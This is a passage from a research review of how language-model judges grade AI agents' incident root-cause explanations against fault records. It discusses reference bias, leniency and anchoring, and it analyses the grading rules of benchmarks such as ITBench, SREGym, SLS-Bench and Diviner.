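Two judges with around 70 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.99 in both languages (F1 accounts for both missed and false matches, and its maximum is 1). A smaller judge, Mistral 7B, fell from 0.95 to 0.91 when the prompt included worked examples, and in Latvian it had trouble specifically with the altered wrong answers. So shared words alone don't make a capable judge accept a wrong answer, at least when the error is a wrong date or name that stands out in a side-by-side comparison. D is harder because it names all the right components and gets only the causal relations wrong.

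Zhao and Li's data include student answers that contradict the reference, which are closer to D. The judges used a rubric that scored the concepts in an answer separately from the relations between them. Contradictory answers averaged 1.27 out of 4 across the three judges and correct ones 3.08, which suggests that judges can detect when an answer contradicts the reference. Even so, with a pass mark of 3, 31% of the answers that the GPT judge passed were wrong according to the official labels. Many of these were probably incomplete rather than false, since partially correct answers averaged 2.48, much closer to the pass mark than the contradictory ones.

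Other experiments changed the reference and left the answer alone. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) concerns the values that an AI agent fills in when it uses a software tool. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and kept the rest of the text. On two benchmarks, the judges became 11 to 51 percentage points more likely to accept wrong values that they had rejected without the altered reference. On a third, where the wrong values came from a simple rule and were apparently easier to spot, the rise was at most 20 points.

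Judges resist a reference more when they know the subject. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), they often failed to follow a swapped reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A model can't know from training which flag a tester changed in a private cluster, so judges of incident explanations will probably follow the recorded fault. If that record is wrong, as some of the labels in OpenRCA were, the judge is likely to accept answers that repeat the mistake.

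Research on search engines shows that shared words can sway a judge even without a reference answer. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted the words of a search query into unrelated passages. Most of the large models did worse on this test than on the paper's other manipulations. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) likewise found that direct overlap with the query still strongly influences relevance judgments. However, relevance is a looser standard than correctness, and a passage that repeats the query at least looks relevant.

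An incident's symptoms are like the query in that an agent can repeat them without having found anything out. There is some evidence that judges ignore this kind of padding. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), researchers lengthened answers by rephrasing the scenario in the question, and the language-model scorer was robust to this. But they added the padding to existing answers. In the file-upload incident, the repeated symptom took up much of the answer, which gave only a vague guess at the cause.

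### Lenient judges and agreement with experts

Some judges are lenient regardless of wording. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small judges on mathematics and general reasoning, and 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. The balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers varies widely between models. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 mathematics verdicts from each of three judges that were given the correct answer. Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% and never rejected a correct answer, while GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers but had a false-negative rate of 10%. All the errors involved units of measurement, so they are better evidence about strictness than about shared vocabulary.

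A judge that reads more carefully might still be too lenient. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which the judge named the student's key error but still scored the solution too high because it looked plausible overall or reached the right endpoint. Similarly, a judge of incident explanations could note that D seems to reverse the order of events, then pass it because it names every component.

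The results closest to incident diagnosis are encouraging. In *SecRespond*, a security expert graded the agents' work at 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found high agreement between a judge and 12 people on whether explanations of software failures got the causes right, though it used only 24 explanations.

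High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't rule out credit for wording, because correct answers usually share more words with the reference than wrong ones do. In *BenGER* (2026), BLEU alone correlated at 0.70 with human reviewers' grades for 45 solutions to German law problems. The judge's scores also tended to rise with word overlap, correlating with ROUGE at between 0.25 and 0.69 across three sets of model-written solutions. Word matching alone probably couldn't achieve a correlation of 0.96 with an expert, but a judge that did could still pass the occasional answer like D.

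## Rejection of correct answers that differ from the reference

A judge that reliably rejects answer D may still wrongly reject answer B. It can notice that D contradicts the reference despite using the same vocabulary, yet fail to work out that B describes the same events as the reference with almost no words in common.

### How a judge comes to fail answer B

Suppose the judge looks in B for each of the four links of the fault record in Scenario 1. B describes the first link, an update to flagd-config, as somebody turning up a number "in the feature-flag settings", and the last, an overloaded frontend-proxy, as a gateway that "could not keep up". A judge can use the function of each part of the shop to match these descriptions to the record. But if it treats the record as the only acceptable answer, it may count flagd-config, the load generator and frontend-proxy as missing because B does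 not name them.

A judge can also reject a correct answer because it lacks detail. An answer that goes straight from the flag to the flood of requests omits the rollout of the pods, one of the links in the record. Comparing the texts is enough to find the gap, but determining whether it matters requires considering the repair. Judges will often encounter such answers, since only 7 of the 99 correct answers in the CloudIR-Bench sample matched the reference precisely.

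The judge's instructions can add to the problem. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges compare answers with a reference, using 2,000 answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. The prompt includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself", presumably because a judge that solves the problem itself may get it wrong. The judge has to go by the reference alone, though it should ignore differences in form and accept any answer that it can convert into the reference.

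These two instructions are easy to follow together when the answer is 0.5 and the reference is 1/2, but harder when the answer is an explanation. The judge has to think about how the shop works to see that B's gateway is the record's frontend-proxy, and it can hardly do that without forming a view of whether B is right.

Even in mathematics, Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct values listed in a different order, or a correct formula that wasn't in its simplest form. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 94.8% of numerical answers, but only 87.1% of those with several values. Among answers in words, it was right 93.3% of the time when the task called for a specific term and 85.3% when only the meaning had to match, as with incident explanations. These figures include false acceptances, so they don't give a rate of false rejection.

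Without the reference, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the best judges in the test, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. False rejection may not have been the judges' main weakness. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 answers from those on which five judges had split three to two, and 709 of them were wrong. They attributed this to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers.

### What a reference solution does to physics marks

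Testing whether the reference itself causes false rejections requires grading the same answers with and without it. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using five models that leading companies released in late 2025. The models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions, most worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 is an old model that got enough wrong to make the marking a useful test. Of the questions, 350 came from GCSE papers (taken in England at about 16), 370 from A-Level papers (taken at about 18), and 431 from university textbooks. Three people from Durham University also marked every answer, and their majority vote normally set the correct mark.

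Each model graded the answers in three conditions. In the blind condition, it received only the question and the answer. In the second, it also received the correct solution. In the third, it instead received a false solution that DeepSeek-V3.2 made by altering the correct one, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

In the table below, "error" is the average gap between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. "Rank" is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the human markers rank the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

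| Judge | Error, blind | Error, correct solution | Error, false solution | Rank, blind | Rank, correct solution | Rank, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
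| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Mean of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

With the correct solution, every judge came closer to the human marks, but none came as close as individual human markers, who differed from their majority by 0.051 on average. With the false solution, errors were two to three and a half times as large as in the blind condition. Rank agreement fell much less, so the judges still mostly ranked better answers above worse ones, even though their marks were far off. An incident benchmark with bad records might also rank its agents in roughly the right order while understating how often they are right. This ranking would become unreliable if one agent's wording happened to be closer to the records than another's.

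Seeing the correct solution made the judges much better at catching wrong answers but no better at recognising right ones. The human markers gave full marks to 652 answers, and on these a judge can only err by giving too low a mark. The error of the five models' mean mark on these answers was 0.079 in the blind condition and 0.084 with the correct solution. All of the overall improvement therefore came from the other 499 answers, where the error, calculated by subtraction, fell from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

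Yeadon and colleagues also looked at the most extreme disagreements, in which all five models gave full marks to an answer that human markers had given zero, or the reverse. Over-crediting fell from 13 cases in the blind condition to 2 when the models were given the correct solution. Most of the 13 were wrong numbers that looked reasonable, such as a force on the bottom of a swimming pool calculated without air pressure. Under-crediting, the equivalent of a false rejection, rose from 9 cases to 12. In one case, all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards when the reference was 9.4. Other cases involved rough estimates, or sound explanations of a physical process in unexpected words, which are the closest to answer B. The researchers suggest that a reference may give the model a stricter template for rejecting valid phrasings.

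That is plausible, but a rise of three cases is very weak evidence for it. Even if all nine blind cases recur among the twelve, so that the solution only added cases, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. (The fall in over-crediting from 13 to 2 is too large to explain this way.) The counts also leave out every answer that only some of the models rejected, so they don't show how common false rejection is. The 652 fully correct answers are better evidence, and they suggest that the correct solution had little effect on false rejections.

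The prompts also differed. Only the one with a solution included an instruction to be strict about what earns credit, which could have caused any extra harshness. But the same prompt also included an instruction to credit a correct method that the solution didn't use.

The comparison between correct and false solutions is cleaner because both used the same prompt, and it shows a much larger effect. With a false solution, the 652 fully correct answers lost between 29% and 60% of their marks on average, depending on the judge. On five questions worth several marks each, including derivations, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

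The judges in these runs had to return a mark without reasoning first, which probably made them worse. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step, its error with the false solution fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still more than twice its blind error of 0.108 with the same kind of reasoning. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which always reasons before it answers, did slightly worse than the ordinary model with either solution. So reasoning doesn't reliably prevent a bad reference from misleading a judge, and the judge may sometimes just spend longer comparing the answer with the reference.

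### When judges overrule the reference

These results seem to conflict with *Judging Against the Reference*, in which judges often failed to follow a swapped reference that contradicted their knowledge. The researchers had 13 judges grade answers to factual questions after replacing the true reference with a false one. Some false references were plausible, and others were answers taken at random from different questions. A verdict counted as correct if it followed the reference, even if the reference was false. With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on the SciQ science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

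However, this accuracy combines two cases. Half of the answers were true, and the judge was supposed to reject them because they differed from the false reference. The other half repeated the false reference, and the judge was supposed to accept them. The table separates the two cases for SciQ, giving the result for plausible replacements first and for random ones second.

| Judge | Rejected true answers | Accepted false answers that matched the reference |
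|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7%, 85.5% | 60.5%, 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.3%, 81.2% | 76.2%, 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.4%, 91.8% | 99.8%, 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5%, 42.1% | 94.1%, 30.3% |

The middle column corresponds to the false solutions in physics, and there the two studies largely agree. All three OpenAI judges rejected most true answers when the reference was false. GPT-4o's low accuracy came from the last column, because it usually rejected false answers that matched a randomly chosen reference. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Yeadon and colleagues couldn't have observed this, because none of their answers were written to match a false solution. Llama-3.3-70B is the real exception, since it passed more than a third of the true answers even when the false reference was plausible.

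The judge's prior knowledge explains much of the remaining difference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's mistaken belief. The loss was small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger when the false reference named somebody famous. SciQ questions cover stable scientific facts, whereas a model must calculate the answer to a physics problem with its own numbers, and a judge that has to return a mark at once can't calculate much.

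The age of the judges probably matters too. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, and the five physics judges are all newer than GPT-5. Newer models may follow a reference more closely, which would help them catch wrong answers when the reference is good but make them more likely to reject correct answers when it is bad.

### What this predicts for incidents

A judge can neither remember nor calculate which fault was injected, so it is in a worse position than when it grades a physics problem it hasn't worked through. Based on the physics results, we should expect it to defer to the fault record. With an accurate record, it should catch most answers like D, but it may be no better at recognising B than it would be without the record.

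If the recorded fault is wrong, the grader will fail agents that find the real cause. In the OpenRCA bank case where the memory label is doubtful, for example, an agent that blamed something else would lose the point no matter how good its evidence was.

*Judging Against the Reference* suggests a narrower problem. A record can conflict with a judge model's general knowledge of software, as the odd link about the load-generator service does in the record for Scenario 1. A judge that treats this link as doubtful might be more lenient towards an answer that omits it, which would be good. But it might also fail answer A for repeating the link, much as GPT-4o failed answers that matched a strange reference.

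Unusual faults carry the same risk. A judge that rated SREGym's failing disk as implausible could reject an agent's correct diagnosis, even with the record in its prompt. This is probably less common than deference to the reference, given how closely GPT-5 followed even absurd references, but neither study tested judges on incidents.

### Do human graders have the same bias?

Machine translation researchers met this problem years before language models were used as judges. They often ask people to rate a translation by comparing it with a reference translation instead of the original text, so raters don't need to know the original language. But a sentence can have many good translations, just as a fault can have many good explanations.

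Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave raters different reference translations of the same sentences and concluded that the reference strongly biased the ratings. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, pointed to possible errors in that analysis. They ran their own experiment with crowd workers whose reliability they checked, and found no significant evidence of the bias.

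The dispute matters because studies of model judges use human grades as the standard. If people also tend to mark down unfamiliar wording when they have a reference, a model judge with the same bias will agree with them and look accurate. The human markers in the physics study had the reference answers too. If those answers biased them, both the markers and the models gave low marks to some correct answers with unusual wording, and the counts of 9 and 12 under-credited answers are too low. If Ma and colleagues are right, this is a minor concern.

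### Anchoring on an earlier score

In psychology, the anchor is usually a number. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% and those who saw 65 guessed 45%, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

A note giving a low earlier score can similarly lower a judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note describing the text as a revision and giving an earlier score. The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points on average, and its share of passing verdicts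 fell by 14 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. The note also included the number of the attempt, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the drop in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried it.

A tester can leave out a random score without losing anything, because it contains no information about the text. The judge does need the information in a fault record, but it makes a mistake when it treats one description of the fault as the only correct one. The two problems can occur together. If a benchmark lets an agent revise its diagnosis and shows the judge the earlier grade, an answer like B could get a low grade for its wording, and that grade could then lower the next one even after the agent rewrites the answer in the record's terms.

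In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five LLM judges reference answers labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score. The references with low labels were also deliberately worse answers, so the label may not be the only reason.

References with full marks had no such effect, and they gave some of the best agreement with human scores. This is reassuring because a fault record is in effect a reference with full marks. Adding a full-mark reference changed GPT-4o's scores on about 46% of the answers in each of two data sets, while its agreement with human scores generally improved. So a judge that changes its scores when given a reference isn't necessarily anchoring on it.

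### The evidence from incidents themselves

Clark and colleagues' account of benchmarks that match predefined labels is still the most direct report of correct diagnoses failing. They explain that such labels are often ambiguous and can overlap. In Scenario 1, for example, both "misconfiguration" and "service overload" would describe the fault reasonably well, but an agent that chose the one that didn't match the predefined label would get no credit.

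This shows that agents do give correct answers outside the expected terms. But Clark and colleagues report this from experience and give no rate, and the graders were programs that looked for exact matches. A language model can at least recognise a paraphrase. The researchers also compared the verdicts of SREGym's judge with an expert's on 100 agent-written diagnoses. That comparison measures overall agreement but doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the diagnoses also differed in what they said about the fault.

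The evidence that judges reject equivalent explanations of incidents is therefore indirect. It comes from physics, mathematics and factual questions, where answers are mostly shorter than a causal chain and correct answers have less room to differ. None of these studies reports how often judges fail answers like B. To measure that, a tester would have to take a diagnosis that engineers agree is correct, reword it or make it less specific without changing the cause, and have the judge grade every version against the same record.

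## Grading with the fault record in view

A judge can only learn which fault the tester injected by reading the fault record, so the prompt's instructions for using that record matter a great deal. Some prompts have the judge check the agent's claims against the record as a statement of fact, while others present the record as a model answer that a good explanation should resemble. Most published prompts combine the two, often in neighbouring sentences.

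### Checking against the reference or matching it

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two instructions in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their judges saw a request and two answers and chose the better one. A choice counted as correct if it matched the human annotators' choice. The five data sets cover tasks such as conversation and summarization, and none involves incidents. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and 11 weaker open models did most of the judging.

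With the RefEval prompt, the judge chooses the answer that better follows the request. The prompt describes the reference as correct and includes an instruction to check the facts in each answer against it. With RefMatch, the judge chooses the answer that shows "closer similarity to the reference". The researchers also tried a prompt with no reference, and an older prompt that included one but gave little guidance on how to use it. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the annotators.

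| Prompt | 11 open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| RefMatch (likeness) | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval (guided) | 79.1% | 87.6% |

Giving judges a reference without telling them how to use it barely helped. RefMatch helped the weaker judges, presumably because similarity to a good answer is a useful clue for a judge that can't assess answers well on its own. GPT-4o could assess them, and RefMatch made it less accurate than having no reference.

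GPT-4o had written its own references, so they gave it little new information. On one deliberately difficult data set, Shi and colleagues had people correct the references. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefMatch then rose from 84.2% to 85.9%, barely above the 85.4% it achieved without a reference, while its accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. With the corrected references, GPT-4.1 was almost equally accurate with the two prompts, at 88.2% and 88.6%. A better reference makes matching less harmful, at least when the good answers resemble the reference.

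Incident judges usually grade one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. When judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, a guided reference raised the average accuracy of the open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. The gain should be much larger for incidents, where the judge depends on the record. Matching answers to the reference could also do more harm there, since nobody designed these data sets to include many correct answers in unfamiliar words.

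Even in RefEval, one of the six rules tells the judge to consider how closely an answer matches the reference, and another discourages content that goes beyond it. Discouraging extra content makes sense for chatbots, which tend to pad their answers. But in Scenario 1, it would count against an agent that reported the flag's name, its old value and the minute it changed. An engineer would want these details, but they aren't in the record.

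### ITBench: names first, then reasons

ITBench's judge, which Jha and colleagues published in January 2026, has a much more structured task. The agent's file identifies each component by its full Kubernetes name (namespace, kind of object and name). The judge matches these names to the record, then scores the choice of root causes, then scores the reasons.

In the first step, the judge may accept a match only if the component's name and kind clearly fit the pattern in the record. It accepts aliases listed in the record, but it may not guess from a component's place in the causal chain.

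These rules prevent most naming problems, partly because the agent knows the required format in advance. An answer such as "the gateway at the shop's entrance" would break the agent's instructions. But the alias list covers only the alternatives its author thought of. If an agent blames the flagd deployment, which serves the changed setting, its answer doesn't match the pattern for flagd-config, which is a different kind of object. Without an alias, the agent gets no credit, although its answer would lead an engineer to nearly the right place.

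The second step computes precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the agent's root causes that are correct. Recall is the share of the recorded root causes that the agent found, with each alias group counted once. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

In Scenario 1, this calculation conflicts with the agent's instructions. The record lists flagd-config, the load generator's deployment and the load generator's pod as root causes. Under its prompt, the agent should mark a component as a cause only if no other cause in the chain explains it. The flag change explains the new deployment settings, which explain the pod's behaviour, so an agent that follows this rule marks only flagd-config. The table applies the published formulas to several possible lists, counting the three recorded causes separately.

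| Components the agent marks as causes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagd-config | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| load-generator pod | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| flagd-config, deployment and pod | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| those three and frontend-proxy | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| frontend-proxy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that follows instructions and names only the earliest cause loses two thirds of its recall. It scores the same as an agent that names only the pod, whose advice would lead an engineer to restart the traffic generator with the same bad setting. An agent that marks nearly everything as a cause scores higher than both. If the deployment and the pod belong to one alias group, the first agent's recall rises to 1/2 and its F1 to 0.67, but the grading still penalizes its correct answer.

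This may have had little effect on the published results. The entity recall figures that Jha and colleagues report all correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 35 (91.4%, for example, is 32 scenarios), which would be unlikely if agents had often scored a third or a half on a scenario. Perhaps most records have only one root cause once aliases are counted, or the researchers converted each scenario's recall to a pass or a fail before averaging.

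In the final step, the judge takes each root cause that the agent identified correctly and checks the agent's description of what was wrong against the record's. It gives 1 if the two mean the same thing, 0.5 if the agent names a similar resource or action but misses at least one key detail, and 0 if the agent's description is wrong or absent. The reasoning score is the average of these scores.

In the prompt's example of the middle score, the record states that a particular feature flag in a ConfigMap was set, but the agent wrote only "configmap updated". (A ConfigMap, such as flagd-config, is the Kubernetes object that holds a program's settings.) As with answer C, whether the missing flag name matters depends on the repair. An engineer who can restore the whole ConfigMap to its previous version doesn't need it.

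The rule doesn't mention the repair, so the judge will probably use the record to decide which details are key. The score then depends on how much detail the record happens to include. The record for Scenario 1 leaves out the flag's name and describes only an update to flagd-config that enabled higher traffic. An agent that gives the same description gets full credit, but it would get half credit if the record also included the flag's name.

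ITBench's score for answer D depends on how the agent fills in the file. D wrongly starts the causal chain at frontend-proxy. If the agent marks only the proxy as a cause, D scores zero on both measures, as it should. If the agent marks all four components, D's F1 is 0.86, and its reasoning score could be perfect because it describes the flag update, the rollout and the flood of requests in the same words as the record. The judge compares these descriptions one component at a time, and neither score depends on which event caused which. To catch D's error, a grader would have to compare the causal links.

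### SREGym: nine questions and a pass mark

SREGym's checklist does cover the direction of causation. Its judge receives the fault record, the agent's prose diagnosis and nine yes-or-no questions, and for each answer it must supply evidence and a level of confidence. The questions form three groups of three, on where the fault began, what kind of fault it was and how far its effects reached. Clark and colleagues compute the share of yeses in each group and average the three shares with equal weights:

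S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

Because the groups are the same size, S is the number of yeses divided by nine. The pass mark is 7/9. An answer that fails a whole group scores at most 6/9, so it can't pass.

The table shows scores for the five test answers from Scenario 1, graded against ITBench's four-link record. The scores are a worked example, not output from SREGym's judge, and they assume a careful reader who accepts any name that clearly identifies a component.

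| Question, in short | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the component where the fault began | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separates the origin from knock-on failures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids giving the wrong component as the origin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Identifies the injected mechanism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives concrete details of what changed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids a wrong type of fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
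| Avoids blaming uninvolved components | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Includes every component in the record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Describes the impact correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

A and B pass, and the other three fail. C falls one point short because it doesn't identify the component whose configuration changed, what the change was or which components lay between the change and the proxy. An engineer who has to edit one setting would need the first two details but probably not the third. Clark and colleagues say the agent's task is to submit a natural-language diagnosis of the root cause, which doesn't obviously require a list of everything affected.

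The pass mark makes this last requirement less strict. An answer that goes straight from the flag to the overloaded proxy loses only the point for listing every component and passes with 8/9. Even "someone set the traffic flag in flagd-config too high" would probably get 7/9, losing one point for the list and one for the impact. An agent can therefore be brief if it is exact about the origin and the change.

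E gets three points for saying almost nothing, because three of the questions give a point for avoiding an error. Three points are too few to change a pass or fail verdict, but they would distort comparisons of raw scores. On SREGym's failing-disk problem, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 (2/9) in any run without added disturbances. E would have outscored all of those diagnoses, which named specific wrong causes.

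A less careful judge that looked for the record's own terms could reverse the verdicts on B and D. B doesn't contain "flagd-config", describe the change as enabling higher traffic or use the recorded component names. The judge could therefore answer no to the same three questions as for C, and B would fail with 6/9. D contains all of those terms. Only the question about knock-on failures directly tests causal order, so the judge could give D as many as eight points. The evaluator's hint for the third question, to verify that the blamed component matches the recorded one, would reduce this to seven, still a pass.

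Clark and colleagues have some evidence that this is uncommon. A domain expert independently labelled 100 of the agents' diagnoses, and three models graded them with the checklist.

| Pair of graders | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

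Sonnet 4.6, the benchmark's default judge, gave grades very close to the expert's. As with SecRespond, that doesn't rule out occasional errors on answers like B or D.

The researchers conclude from the last row that verdicts depend mainly on the checklist and not on the choice of model. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rows above it. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, yet they disagreed with each other on only 3. Because the verdicts are pass or fail, GPT-5.4 must also have disagreed with the expert on all 12 of the diagnoses where Kimi did.

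Something in the checklist or the records may have led both models to the same readings. They would produce this pattern if they applied a question such as "includes every component" more literally than the expert did. Shared leniency or a dozen debatable labels from a single expert could also produce it. The paper doesn't give the direction of the disagreements. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because judges that rely on the same text will tend to agree whether they use it well or badly. Shi and colleagues found that guided references raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

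The choice of judge also matters for the rankings. According to the Sonnet judge, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 72.6% of SREGym's problems without added disturbances, and Codex 70.0%. The 2.6-point gap is smaller than the rate at which even that judge disagreed with the expert. Claude Code also ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the judge was grading diagnoses from its own model.

### SLS-Bench: permission to say more

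*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) addresses the problem of extra detail. Its agents read a log file averaging 56,000 entries and write a long incident summary covering the system's structure, the phases of the incident and the root cause. The researchers generated the logs from 90 real incident reports, along with a reference summary of about 2,400 words for each. The judge compares the agent's summary with this reference and never sees the logs.

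The rubric has seven parts, including the diagnosis, the order of events and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. It explicitly allows an answer to be more specific than the reference. The judge should not deduct for exact values, host names or times if they fit the reference's account and the agent's own observations support them. The agent may also split or merge phases of the incident if it omits no important change. If one mistake leads to several others, the judge is supposed to record the underlying mistake once instead of deducting for each consequence.

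Under these rules, an agent that adds the flag's name and old value to an account of Scenario 1 should lose no credit. But one part of the rubric checks whether the agent hedges on the same important points as the reference, so an agent that found better evidence than the reference's author could lose credit for being more confident.

The judge, GPT-5.2, didn't reliably follow the permission. It had assigned the intended label to 90% of a calibration set made from ten problems, but in the full runs it sometimes penalized harmless additions, such as extra values from the logs, and rewriting the rubric didn't stop this. Iakovlev and colleagues therefore added Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge and averaged the two scores. Sonnet tolerated additions more often but missed more real errors, and it assigned the intended label only 62% of the time.

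If GPT-5.2 wrongly gives a summary 0.75 and Sonnet gives it 1, averaging the scores gives 0.875, which leaves half of the unfair deduction in place. Averaging also adds half of the credit that Sonnet wrongly gives to flawed summaries. The two judges ranked the agents' models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but an individual summary can still lose points for being precise.

SLS-Bench also tests rewording on incident reports, which the studies of physics and mathematics did not do. Iakovlev and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 90 reference summaries without changing their meaning. The model also produced versions that kept most of the wording but changed the meaning. They measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of distinct words the texts share by the number that occur in either.

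| Version of the reference | Word overlap | GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New meaning, similar wording | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

This is the best evidence so far that judges given the fault record can grade incident explanations by their meaning. Both judges gave nearly full marks to the rephrased versions and marked down the altered ones heavily, even though the altered ones shared many more words with the reference.

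This test is fairly easy, however. B's overlap with A is only 0.11 by the same measure, so the rephrased summaries stayed much closer to their references than B does. They probably kept the technical names, which are the hardest words to recognise in another form. They also kept the substance and the main sections, so the experiment doesn't cover answers that are less detailed, like C, or that skip a link. The altered versions changed the substance of long reports, and those changes may be easier to notice than one reversed chain in a short diagnosis. The researchers checked ten examples of each kind by hand.

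The judges may still be somewhat too strict, judging by a small human study. One evaluator graded 25 summaries against the logs, using a shortened rubric and an overview of each incident. The human and automatic scores ranked the five models in the same order, but the best model averaged 0.95 from the evaluator and only 0.63 from the judges. Iakovlev and colleagues attribute the higher human scores to the more lenient short rubric, which is plausible. The best summaries may also have contained correct observations that were in the logs but not in the reference. One evaluator and five incidents are too few to separate these explanations.

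### Diviner: the exact cause and a useful direction

Another option is not to force answers like C into a single verdict. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates real incidents in Meta's infrastructure. Nobody injected these faults, so the reference comes from records that responders reviewed after fixing the problem. The researchers exclude cases that lack a reliable reference or enough evidence to check the agent's claims.

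The judge gives three separate scores:

- Exact cause: the agent identified the specific mechanism that caused the incident. Restating the symptoms or naming only the affected component earns nothing.
- Useful direction: the agent narrowed the search towards the correct subsystem or mechanism, even if it didn't find the exact cause. Broad guesses earn nothing.
- Groundedness: the agent's claims follow from the evidence it cites, with the right source, time and scope.

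Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60%, and its average groundedness score was 80%. If every exact diagnosis also counts as a useful direction, the agent's diagnosis was helpful but incomplete in about 15% of cases. A pass-or-fail judge would have had to mark each of those diagnoses right or wrong, so the agent's reported success rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 60%, depending on how strict the judge was.

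For Scenario 1, C would get credit for direction, because an engineer would at least know to look for a recent configuration change that affected traffic, but probably not for the exact cause. E would get neither, because "a configuration problem" is a broad guess. D names the right components but directs the engineer to the proxy first, so it should also get neither.

Under the rule against restating symptoms, the wrong answer in CloudIR-Bench's file-upload incident would also get no credit for repeating what users had noticed.

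Scoring exact cause, direction and groundedness separately can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In a controlled comparison, Ghosh and colleagues ran Diviner on both Claude and Codex. The two versions scored similarly on exact cause (30% and 31%) and direction (44% and 47%), but Codex scored 74% for groundedness and Claude 65%, a difference an engineer would want to know about when deciding how far to trust a diagnosis.

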